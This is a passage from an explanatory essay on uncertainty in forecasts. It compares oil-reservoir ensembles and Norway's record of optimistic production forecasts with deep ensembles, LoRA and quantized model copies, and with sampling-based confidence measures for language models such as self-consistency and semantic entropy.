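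A less innocent explanation is that forecasters have incentives to predict high production. Companies approve projects that look profitable, and a forecaster may have moved to another job before any oil is produced. In *Delusions of Success* (2013), a comment on an article by Dan Lovallo and Kahneman, Bent Flyvbjerg argues that the two men underrate deliberate "cooking" of forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had tested technical, economic, psychological and political explanations against data from transport projects, and the political ones fitted best. An executive who is honestly mistaken will welcome a reference class, but one who needs a high number can choose a flattering class or argue that this project is special. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) states that the hardest part of using a reference class is finding good comparison projects with valid data.

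The main evidence of deliberate distortion in Norway's forecasts is their link to the oil price. Bratvold and colleagues found that forecasts were more optimistic after periods of low prices, when a project would need a higher production forecast to look profitable. The price in the same year explained only 5% of the variation in their smoothed shortfall curve, but the price two years earlier explained 29% and the price three years earlier explained 57%.

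This is weak evidence. Smoothing makes neighbouring years resemble each other, so 22 years of data contain far fewer than 22 independent points. The strongest result is also the best of four lags. If low prices tempt managers to inflate their forecasts, we would also expect a clear link with the price in the year of the decision, unless managers settled on the numbers long before then. Nesvold and Bratvold included the price two years before the decision among their 16 features, and it did not help predict the bias of individual fields.

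Incentives also explain the optimism better than they explain the narrow ranges. A manager who wants approval has reason to raise the mean and hide the downside, which fits the inflated low case, but has little reason to leave out high outcomes. Yet after the correction for optimism, too many outcomes were above the P90 as well. Honest overconfidence and narrow inputs explain this more easily. The Norwegian data don't cover how teams worked or what their companies rewarded, so we can't use them to determine precisely how much each cause contributed.

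Slow feedback helps to explain why the errors lasted. A reservoir engineer may wait a decade for the result of one forecast, whereas a weather forecaster learns the outcome the next day, thousands of times in a career. By the time the reservoir result arrives, new wells have made it hard to compare with the original plan. In Nandurdikar and Wallace's 2011 study of projects around the world, teams rated their own production forecasts "good" or "excellent" in 75% of cases, but Nesvold and Bratvold point out that the outcomes looked the same whether the rating was high or low. Bratvold and colleagues therefore regard routinely comparing forecasts with actual production as the first step towards better forecasts, before any improvement to the models.

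### What the record says about ensembles

The Norwegian data do not show which forecasts came from ensembles. Bratvold and colleagues assume that many central values were base cases and that the numbers generally did not come from a consistent analysis of uncertainty. Some operators probably used simpler methods in the 1990s. Even a company that had an ensemble may have picked two of its members as the low and high cases, which is how Nesvold and Bratvold explain why the annual values add up too neatly.

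It is also unclear which probabilities the low and high estimates represent, because early guidelines did not specify them. An operator who meant the 25th and 75th percentiles would expect only half of the outcomes to fall within the range, which is about what happened after four years. But that interpretation can't explain why fewer than 30% fell within the range after two years, or why early production persistently fell short.

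Companies made these forecasts before the fields had produced anything, so any ensembles behind them were prior ensembles, and the record cannot be used to test history matching. The errors in the record also include some that no set of rock models would cover, such as those caused by slow drilling or equipment failures on the platform. Wider use of probabilistic methods did not by itself fix overconfidence in Norway, but this finding reflects how companies made and reported forecasts and does not measure how well ensembles perform.

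A single accurate forecast is little evidence of whether a forecasting method is reliable. ExxonMobil expected one field off West Africa to yield 104 million barrels, and it yielded 99 million. The total was close partly because errors cancelled out and engineers intervened. Gas and water increased faster than the model had predicted, but the wells were more productive and the reservoir held more oil. The company also changed its injection plan, drilled a replacement well and treated wells for mineral scale 20 times instead of the planned nine. Setså (2025) reported that Aker BP combines ensembles of reservoir models with operational and drilling data to produce what it calls unbiased forecasts. Including operational risks is a sensible response to the Norwegian record, but testing the claim that the forecasts are unbiased will take years of production.

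*Monotone-Constrained Diffusion Models for Long-Horizon Production Forecasting* (September 2026) measured the coverage of a machine-learning ensemble made up of production curves rather than models of rock. The researchers generated 100 possible curves for each well in datasets from Pennsylvania, Alberta and British Columbia. Ranges that should have contained 80% of later measurements contained 53% to 56%, and 90% ranges contained 64% to 67%, because the curves differed too little from one another. The researchers then used half of the test wells to find a single factor by which to stretch the curves around their mean. On the other half, ranges meant to contain 50% of measurements had contained 30% to 32% before stretching and contained 53% to 54% afterward. In this case, the ensemble's spread was still useful once it was rescaled using known outcomes.

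## Deep ensembles of neural networks and language models

A deep ensemble resembles an ensemble of reservoir models in that all its members fit the same data but differ in ways the data leave open. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

| Reservoir ensemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|
| A realization of the rock | A network trained from another random start |
| The geological concept | The architecture (the network's design), the sources of data and the training objective |
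| Measured production | Training data |
| History matching | Training |

If the architecture, the data or the objective leads to a mistake, all the members of a deep ensemble are likely to make it, just as all the members of a geostatistical ensemble are likely to share an error caused by a wrong geological concept.

A reservoir team states its prior by writing down a probability distribution for each uncertain input, so a partner can object to it. A deep ensemble's prior is instead implicit in the architecture, the random starting weights and the training procedure, and researchers disagree about what that prior is. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) presents the ensemble as an exact Bayesian average under a prior learned from the training data. A reservoir team would likewise be using its production data twice if it chose its input distributions after seeing the data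 and then fitted its models to them. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies deep ensembles to El Niño, points out that even an infinitely large ensemble does not converge to the true posterior, because each member settles on one of many separate good solutions.

Developers also have no useful prior ensemble to check against the data before fitting, because the output of an untrained network is meaningless. But feedback comes much sooner than in an oil field, since developers can test a trained network on thousands of known answers in an afternoon.

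### Training the members and splitting their uncertainty

Deep ensembles became a standard method after Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed them as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The recipe is short:

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution. For a classifier, this is a probability for each class. For a numerical forecast, it can be a mean and a variance.
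2. Train it with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the network reports the true probabilities. The usual choice is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability given to what actually happened.
3. Repeat the training several times on the same data, each time with new random starting weights and the examples in a new order.
4. Average the predicted distributions.

The original paper also tried training on slightly altered inputs designed to mislead the network, but this is optional. The log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the members' average log loss, though it can be higher than the best member's.

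For a numerical forecast, the uncertainty splits in the same way as it did for geological concepts:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

Suppose three networks forecast tomorrow's temperature as 18, 20 and 22 degrees, each with a variance of 4. The variance between the three forecasts is 2.7, so the total variance is 6.7. If all three had forecast 20, the total variance would be 4, even if the temperature then reached 30.

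People often call the first part chance and the second missing knowledge. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn that the corresponding split for classifiers is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. For example, the effect of cloud cover looks like chance if the networks receive only the date, but they can learn it if they also receive a satellite image.

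Classifiers need a different measure, because their outputs are probabilities. The entropy of a prediction is the sum of −p ln p over the possible answers, measured in nats. It is zero for a certain prediction and at most 0.69 when there are two possible answers. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, write the split as

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

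Suppose one member gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Their average is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.611 nats. The members' entropies are 0.325 and 0.693 nats, which average 0.509. The difference between 0.611 and 0.509, about 0.10 nats, measures the members' disagreement.

| Probability of "yes" from two members | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
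|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

When two members both predict 0.5, they don't disagree, but the entropy of their average shows their uncertainty. When both predict 0.99, all three numbers in the row are close to zero, so they give no warning if the right answer is "no".

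An ordinary ensemble also leaves out the variation that Jiménez and colleagues exposed by drawing new datasets from the same source. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that randomness in training contributed more than this variation, so in those tests a deep ensemble captured the larger of the two. But drawing new datasets from the same source does not reveal flaws in the source or the architecture.

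### Visible and invisible error in language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimated how much of a language model's missing knowledge an ensemble reveals. They divide the log loss on the next token into two parts. The irreducible loss, E, would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The rest is reducible, and for a calibrated model it equals the information about the next token that the preceding text contains but the model fails to use. The models they tested seem nearly calibrated, since correcting the calibration of 45 public models lowered their losses by less than 0.34%.

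The reducible loss of an average member then splits exactly in two, as the thermometers' squared error did:

average loss of the members − E = spread + (loss of the ensemble − E)

The spread is how much combining the members reduces the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the visible part because it shows up as disagreement among the members. The invisible part is the error that remains in the combined prediction. This includes any error the members share, for example because no network of their size could represent the right answer.

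To combine the members, the researchers mainly average the logarithms of their probabilities and rescale the results to add up to one. For the members at 0.9 and 0.5, this gives "yes" a probability of 0.75. If the answer is "yes", the members' average loss is 0.399 and the combined loss is 0.288. If it is "no", the two losses are 1.498 and 1.386. The improvement, which is the spread, is 0.112 nats either way, so anyone can calculate it without knowing the answer. The combined loss is the invisible part because it depends on the answer. With a plain average of the probabilities, the improvement would depend on the answer too, at 0.04 nats for "yes" and 0.29 for "no".

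The study included 72 comparisons between public language models. In the most controlled comparisons, the models differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. These models came from three families released for experiments: Pythia, DataDecide (trained on either of two collections of text, C4 and Dolma) and Delphi. Other comparisons paired similar models, such as Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. The models in the largest pair had 671 billion parameters each. The researchers also trained small models that predict text one character at a time. They measured losses on web pages collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that the public models had seen the text in training.

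Both parts shrank as the models grew, approximately following power laws:

spread ∝ N^(−γ)  and  invisible loss ∝ N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in a member. A larger exponent means a faster decline.

| Family | Parameters per member | Spread exponent γ | Invisible exponent α | Projected visible share at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% (12 to 23%) |
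| DataDecide, C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.16 | 0.24 | 17% (10 to 20%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 19% (11 to 23%) |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 | 33% (17 to 42%) |
| Delphi | 0.4 billion to 9.7 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 | 20% (11 to 25%) |
| Character models | 0.9 million to 170 million | 0.08 | 0.17 | 13% (11 to 14%) |

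For Delphi, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the spread by 37% and the invisible loss by 53%. The visible share of the reducible loss, which appears as disagreement among ensemble members, therefore grows with size, but only from 9.3% at 447 million parameters to 14.4% at 9.7 billion. These figures include a correction that estimates the spread of a very large ensemble, so they are not low merely because each ensemble had three members.

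The spread itself fell by about half over that range, from 0.031 to 0.016 nats per byte of text. The predictions in an ensemble of larger models therefore differ less, but their differences account for a larger share of the remaining error.

All the shares depend on E, which nobody knows. The figures of 9.3% and 14.4% assume that E is 0.334 nats per byte, the lowest loss of any model the researchers tried on this text. Apart from sampling error, the true value can't be higher than that, but it could be lower. If E were 0.260, the bottom of the range they consider plausible, Delphi's visible share would rise only from 7.6% to 8.7% as the models grew. If E were below about 0.20, the share would fall. The ranges in the table reflect only this uncertainty about E.

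The exponents are also less certain than they look. Pythia's spread exponent is 0.20 in the table, but 0.14 when the fit includes the two smallest models. If the total reducible loss, rather than its invisible part, follows a power law, the projected visible share eventually passes 100%, which is impossible. Both assumptions fit the existing models about equally well, so the projections to a trillion parameters are speculative. The low visible shares in the models already measured are better supported.

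A small share could still be useful if it shows where the errors are largest. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth and measured how far the members' predictions were from that model's at each position in a text. For the largest ensembles in the four public families tested, spread explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this error, while the entropy of one member explained 10% to 27%. For the character models, entropy predicted the error better at every size. However, the stand-in limits what the test can show. For the Qwen pairs, it was another Qwen model, so a mistake common to the whole family would have counted as correct.

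### LoRA ensembles and other cheap variants

Training a large language model several times from scratch is too expensive for almost everyone, so researchers look for members that can share most of the work. One option is late branching: train a single model for a while, then continue from that point several times with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their character models and found that the loss of spread follows a simple rule:

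share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445

Members that share half of their training lose about 63% of the spread that fully independent members would have. If they share 90%, the rule predicts a loss of about 82%, although that is beyond the range tested. The rule also fails for members that share all of their training, which must have no spread. The experiment used only one original model at each size, so the exact numbers are rough. But at every size tested, branches that separated after 62.5% of the training kept only 25% to 38% of the independent spread, while those that separated in the first 1% kept at least 90%. Separate random starts therefore matter less than a long period of separate training.

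Models made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) share even more. LoRA freezes a trained model, adds small matrices to its layers, and trains only those matrices. A company can make five LoRA versions for a fraction of the cost of five full models. In the same experiments, pairs of LoRA models that branched after 62.5% of the training had only 9% to 18% of the independent spread. Their combined predictions were also worse than those of a single model whose weights had all continued training, so the low spread did not mean low error. The LoRA models also used a different training algorithm from the full models, which may account for some of the difference.

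In the reservoir comparison, the frozen model is part of the geological concept. Five LoRA versions can disagree about whatever the additional training left open, such as how to classify a borderline insurance claim. But if the frozen model has learned the wrong date for a treaty, all five start with that error, and nothing in the insurance data will correct it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which Mühlematter and colleagues reported good diversity and calibration for LoRA ensembles in classification. However, Mühlematter and colleagues compared these ensembles with other models fine-tuned from one shared base, so they did not measure what independent pretraining would have added.

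The members of a BatchEnsemble share one large weight matrix in each layer from the start, and each member modifies it with a small set of its own numbers. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, whereas a BatchEnsemble with four members needs about 1.008 million. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that the members disagreed little and that the ensemble's accuracy, calibration and ability to detect unfamiliar inputs were close to those of a single network.

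Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a training reward for disagreement between members, and tested it on late branches of four sizes. The reward increased the spread by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but it also made the individual members worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit. The extra disagreement mostly reflected new errors and revealed little of the error the members already shared.

In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg likewise find the strongest uncertainty estimates in ensembles that train several full networks to separate solutions. But they also rate some single-network methods highly for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These measure how far an input lies from the training data, so they don't rely on disagreement between networks.

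### One larger network instead

A developer who has enough computing power for an ensemble could use it for a larger network instead. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network can match an ensemble's performance, and that ensembles don't always give better uncertainty estimates or more robust predictions.

Later results suggest that the answer depends on the kind of data and the size of the models. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of graph networks, which process data about linked items. In well-known image-recognition benchmarks, an ensemble gives the correct answers about 20% more probability than a single network does. For classification with graph networks, the improvement was below 1%. The improvement was no larger on data that differed from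 the training data, where an ensemble should be most useful. Increasing the number of members from five to ten changed almost nothing.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that ensembles of language models will eventually have a lower loss than single larger models. This happens when the ensemble's spread exceeds the improvement from the larger size. Both quantities shrink as models grow, but the spread shrinks more slowly, so it will eventually exceed the improvement if the power laws continue to hold. The researchers don't know at what size this will happen. For two Pythia models against one of twice the size, trained on the same data, they estimate between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For DataDecide models with equal training computation, they estimate between 20 billion and 750 billion.

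Most of the ensembles they tested on ordinary text were still worse than the larger model. In one comparison, a pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a 1% lower loss than a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. The pair tied with a 598-million-parameter model that was trained on more data, using nearly the same total training compute. Many ensembles did better than single models on chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, where the members disagreed more. The researchers also cite Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that ensembles beat larger single models when training reused a limited dataset many times.

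This debate is mainly about whether an ensemble or a single larger network predicts better. But a developer who chooses the larger network has no ensemble members to compare and must rely on the network's own probabilities. It therefore also matters how much disagreement among members would help identify likely errors that those probabilities miss.

### Disagreement as a warning of error

People who run language models on their own computers usually quantize them, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Two copies of a model at different precisions form an ensemble that takes very little compute to make. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) tested whether such copies disagree more when the model is wrong. The study used 8,398 multiple-choice questions and two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. An 8-bit copy of each model chose an answer,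 and a second copy with fewer bits was given the same question. The warning score was higher when the second copy assigned less probability to the chosen answer.

The test measures the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Warning score | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
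|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Disagreement after reordering the options | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The 6-bit copy was no better than entropy, which requires no extra computation. The two scores also ranked the questions in much the same order for the smaller model, so the copy mostly duplicated information already in the model's own probabilities. Combining them improved the AUROC by less than 0.01. When Khan and T fitted a warning score on one subject area and applied it to another, adding disagreement raised the average AUROC only from 0.643 to 0.648.

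Coarser copies did not help. The disagreement term from the entropy split, calculated across four 4-bit copies, had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. With a 3-bit copy, one measure of disagreement fell to 0.410, worse than guessing, because a badly damaged copy answers almost at random, so it disagrees most with confident answers. Random noise of the same size in the weights was about as informative as rounding. The study covers two small models and a simple form of rounding, but its results fit those for late branching and LoRA, since quantized copies share all their training.

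Moving the answer options by one place was more informative. In one example, the 8-bit copy gave a wrong answer about developed countries a probability of 97%, and the 6-bit copy gave it 96%. After the options moved, the 8-bit copy gave the same answer only 29%. The error apparently depended on the option's position in the list. Both copies had that weakness, so only changing the question exposed it.

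Disagreement can be a poor guide to errors even when ensemble members are properly independent. Bernardino and Aparicio simulated reviewers who could check only 10% of a classifier's decisions. Some cases were ordinary, and others came from changed data on which the members' predictions scattered more. Every case also had an ambiguity that affected all members equally. In all 40 settings, reviewers found fewer of the errors by checking the cases with the most disagreement than by checking those with the highest entropy. The difference was 13 to 65 percentage points.

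Averaging explains much of this. When members scatter independently, their individual errors largely cancel out, so the average is often right even where they disagree strongly. The errors that remain come mostly from the shared ambiguity. For classifiers that average the members' log-odds, Bernardino and Aparicio prove that, once the average is known, the scatter can change the probability of error by at most

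0.23 × (τ₁² − τ₀²) ÷ (M s²)

where M is the number of members, s is the standard deviation of the shared ambiguity, and τ₀ and τ₁ are the standard deviations of the members' own noise on ordinary and changed data. With s = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3 and τ₁ = 0.9, the limit is 22 percentage points for 3 members and 1.3 for 50. A larger ensemble measures disagreement more precisely but has less use for it.

The simulation contains no trained networks, and it assumes that the shared ambiguity does not increase on changed data. If unfamiliar inputs also increase the shared error, as seems likely in practice, disagreement would be a better warning than these results suggest.

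Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that spread was a better guide than entropy for the larger public models. That need not conflict with the results above, because the studies predict different things. Entropy includes chance as well as missing knowledge, and both can make an answer wrong, so it is a sensible score for finding wrong answers. Spread leaves out most of the chance, so it is better suited to finding places where a better model would improve the prediction.

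In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained five networks to reproduce simulations of the air pressure and friction on a car's surface, then tested them on changed data. A simulation gives the same result every time, so every error comes from the networks. The training data contained only fastbacks, cars with a sloping rear. On new fastbacks, ranges that should have contained 95% of the values contained 68%.

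Some of that shortfall comes from having only five members. If the true value were a sixth draw from the same normal distribution as the five predictions, a range of 1.96 standard deviations either side of their mean would contain it about 85% of the time. The rest of the shortfall suggests that the networks shared errors. Multiplying the spread by factors between 2.6 and 3.4, chosen using 100 other fastbacks, raised the coverage to 95%. Coverage stayed at about 95% for notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and for estate cars.

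That average hid the fact that the spread grew less than the error on unfamiliar shapes. The typical error in pressure was 35% larger on estate cars than on fastbacks, but the spread was only 11% larger. The total spread for each car distinguished estates from fastbacks fairly well (AUROC 0.88), but for notchbacks it did little better than guessing (0.56). A single correction factor can't fix this, because it widens the ranges for familiar and unfamiliar cars by the same proportion.

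## Sampling one language model many times

The easiest way to get many predictions is to send the same prompt to one language model several times. The weights, which hold what the model learned in training, stay the same between runs, and only the random choice of tokens changes. This is like drawing many reservoir realizations under one geological concept, which can't be used to test whether the concept is right. Even a deep ensemble varies more, because each member is trained separately.

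### Temperature

A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the answers vary. Before each random choice, the computer raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens)

Suppose a model has to give the year a minor composer died, and each year is a single token. The probabilities at T = 1 are invented for this example.

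| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 1876 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1847 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Entropy, nats | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.02 |

The model's answers look fairly certain in the first column and uncertain in the last, but it has the same information about the composer in all three. The ranking of the years by probability doesn't change either, so if the composer died in 1876, the wrong year remains the most likely answer at every temperature. Raising the temperature is therefore rather like inflating a reservoir ensemble.

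*Mapping from Meaning* (2025), which tested Llama 2 models, describes changing the temperature as sampling from the same distribution in a different shape. Such changes could improve calibration, but accuracy fell at the same time.

### Voting and semantic entropy

Agreement voting, which researchers usually call self-consistency, has three steps:

1. Run the prompt several times at a temperature above zero.
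2. Take the final answer from each reply and ignore the reasoning that led to it.
3. Return the most common answer.

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method of sampling a model many times and taking the most common answer to improve accuracy. Others then began to use the share of replies that give that answer, called the agreement, as a measure of confidence.

Whether voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of runs. If the other 60% are divided equally among ten wrong answers, the right one will win almost every large vote. But if those runs all give the same wrong answer, a vote of 11 runs is right only 25% of the time, and a vote of 101 runs about 2% of the time. Voting sometimes reduces accuracy in practice too. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites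 a study by Utkarsh Bahuguna of two small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting reduced accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other.

Counting identical answers works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy therefore groups answers by meaning. A second model checks whether two answers imply each other, and if they do, they go in the same group. Semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups, where p is the share of answers in a group.

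Suppose ten replies about the composer fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The entropy would be 0.80 whichever group was right. If all ten replies gave 1874, it would be zero, even if each was worded differently and the composer had died in 1876. The measure is also coarse with only ten replies, since one reply with a different answer raises it from zero to 0.33.

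*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, Nature, 2024) tested whether the method could detect what the paper calls confabulations, answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

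They ran six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and mathematical word problems. They calculated the entropy from ten answers per question. Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers. Ordinary entropy, which also counts differences in wording, averaged 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.698.

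For longer texts, the researchers split biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered them from scratch.

The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" in some replies and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that semantic entropy does not detect errors a model makes consistently, such as those caused by a common misconception in its training data. They took the method's success as a sign that arbitrary errors were a major part of models' mistakes at the time.

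### Wrong answers that repeat

As models have grown, arbitrary errors have become a smaller share of their mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. It defined an error as self-consistent if the model's default answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

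They then tested ways of detecting the errors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including one from a third family, Mistral. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because self-consistent errors have an entropy close to zero, while right answers sometimes vary a little and so look more doubtful. But scores that don't compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors. For a score based on the model's own token probabilities, the AUROC was 0.65 to 0.86 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 to 0.63 for self-consistent ones, so the models often gave repeated errors about as much probability as correct answers.

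On hard questions, an answer that a model gives consistently can still be wrong about half the time. Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* The answers came from 53 people on a graduate course, who ran each question 50 times. On GPQA, the largest model reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. For 28% of the questions, everyone who ran them got a confident wrong answer. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had lower average agreement (82% against 89%), but its majority answer was right slightly more often.

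GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is not a reasoning model. The participants didn't record which version they used, and a few GPQA questions are ambiguous or may have the wrong answer listed. In a smaller check with 48 questions and ten runs of each, Ding found a similar pattern in newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share wrong at that level of agreement was 20%. Agreement was at least weakly related to correctness throughout the main study, and stopping once the answers agreed took 60% fewer runs without increasing the error rate.

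Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the same data to study why wrong answers agree. They used some of the runs to estimate how often a model gives each answer to a question, simulated independent draws with those frequencies, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in the remaining runs. For the GPT-4.1 family, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers to GPQA, and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. For five open models, it reproduced essentially all of it on both tests. Independent draws can therefore repeat the same wrong answer because they all come from the same mistaken distribution, just as a set of realizations can share a wrong concept.

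Most leading models now generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. To isolate the effect of this reasoning, Althoubi used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can run with reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Each answered every problem eight times. For problems with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random were the same. For example, if four of five wrong answers are the same, 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.6.

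Reasoning increased this chance in all ten comparisons, which covered two models and five benchmarks. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on 500 mathematics problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that a model got wrong in more than half of its runs, from 37% to 14% on average, but resampling was less able to find the errors that remained. Agreement still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94 with reasoning and 0.87 to 0.96 without it. Weighting the votes by various measures of the model's confidence did not significantly improve on a plain vote in any of 280 tests.

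A model can also state its confidence as a number. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The figures are AUROCs.

| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 run | Agreement, 2 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Average of the two, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
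| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Averaging stated confidence and agreement over two runs did better than agreement alone over eight, so stated confidence must contain information that agreement lacks. But both scores come from the same model weights, so a misconception the model learned in training can raise both.

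### How later training narrows the answers

A newly trained base model only continues text. Developers then usually train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), on pairs of better and worse answers (often by direct preference optimization, or DPO), and with rewards for correct results. This further training makes the model more useful but can make its answers much less varied.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers were grouped as having the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero whether the answer was right or wrong. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the share to 62%, but increasing the temperature to 1.5 only reduced it to 38%. The share also depends heavily on how answers are grouped. Liu's main method, which compared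 pairs of neighbouring words, gave 40%, while a method based on similarity of meaning gave 79%.

The base version of Qwen3-14B gave answers that all fell into a single group for 1.0% of questions, while the version with later training did so for 28.5%. The effect was far smaller in the other model families Liu tested, at 0.5% to 5.5%, so it depends on how developers train a model.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*) tracked the loss of variety through the training stages of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish the intermediate models. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The final reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's variety, and the final model that answers directly kept 34%. Versions that had only the reward stage kept 93% on average. The reasoning model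 lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning on examples from just two other models. Liu, by contrast, traced the loss in another family mainly to DPO. The choice of training data may therefore matter as much as the method.

Some of this narrowing is an improvement. On a set of school mathematics problems, the reasoning model was right in 93% of attempts and the base model in 56%, so much of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a programming test. History matching also narrows a reservoir ensemble, which is appropriate as long as the data justify it. Someone who gets ten identical answers from a model can't tell from them whether training removed its errors or only its variety.

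Switching off the reasoning did not bring the variety back. Karouzos and colleagues compared all the final outputs, whereas Althoubi compared only the wrong ones, so this result need not contradict Althoubi's. Without reasoning, the Olmo models' answers to mathematics problems contradicted one another more often, which fits Althoubi's finding.

### Rewording the question

Resampling keeps the prompt fixed, so it can't show how much an answer depends on the exact wording. Suppose a model gives answer X in all ten runs of one wording, but a second wording with the same meaning gives X four times and Y six times. The entropy is zero for the first wording alone and 0.61 nats for all 20 answers together. In the entropy split, with wordings in place of ensemble members, 0.27 nats of this total comes from disagreement between the two wordings.

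*Mapping from Meaning* found that paraphrasing improved calibration more than any other meaning-preserving change it tested. Unlike changing the temperature, paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy.

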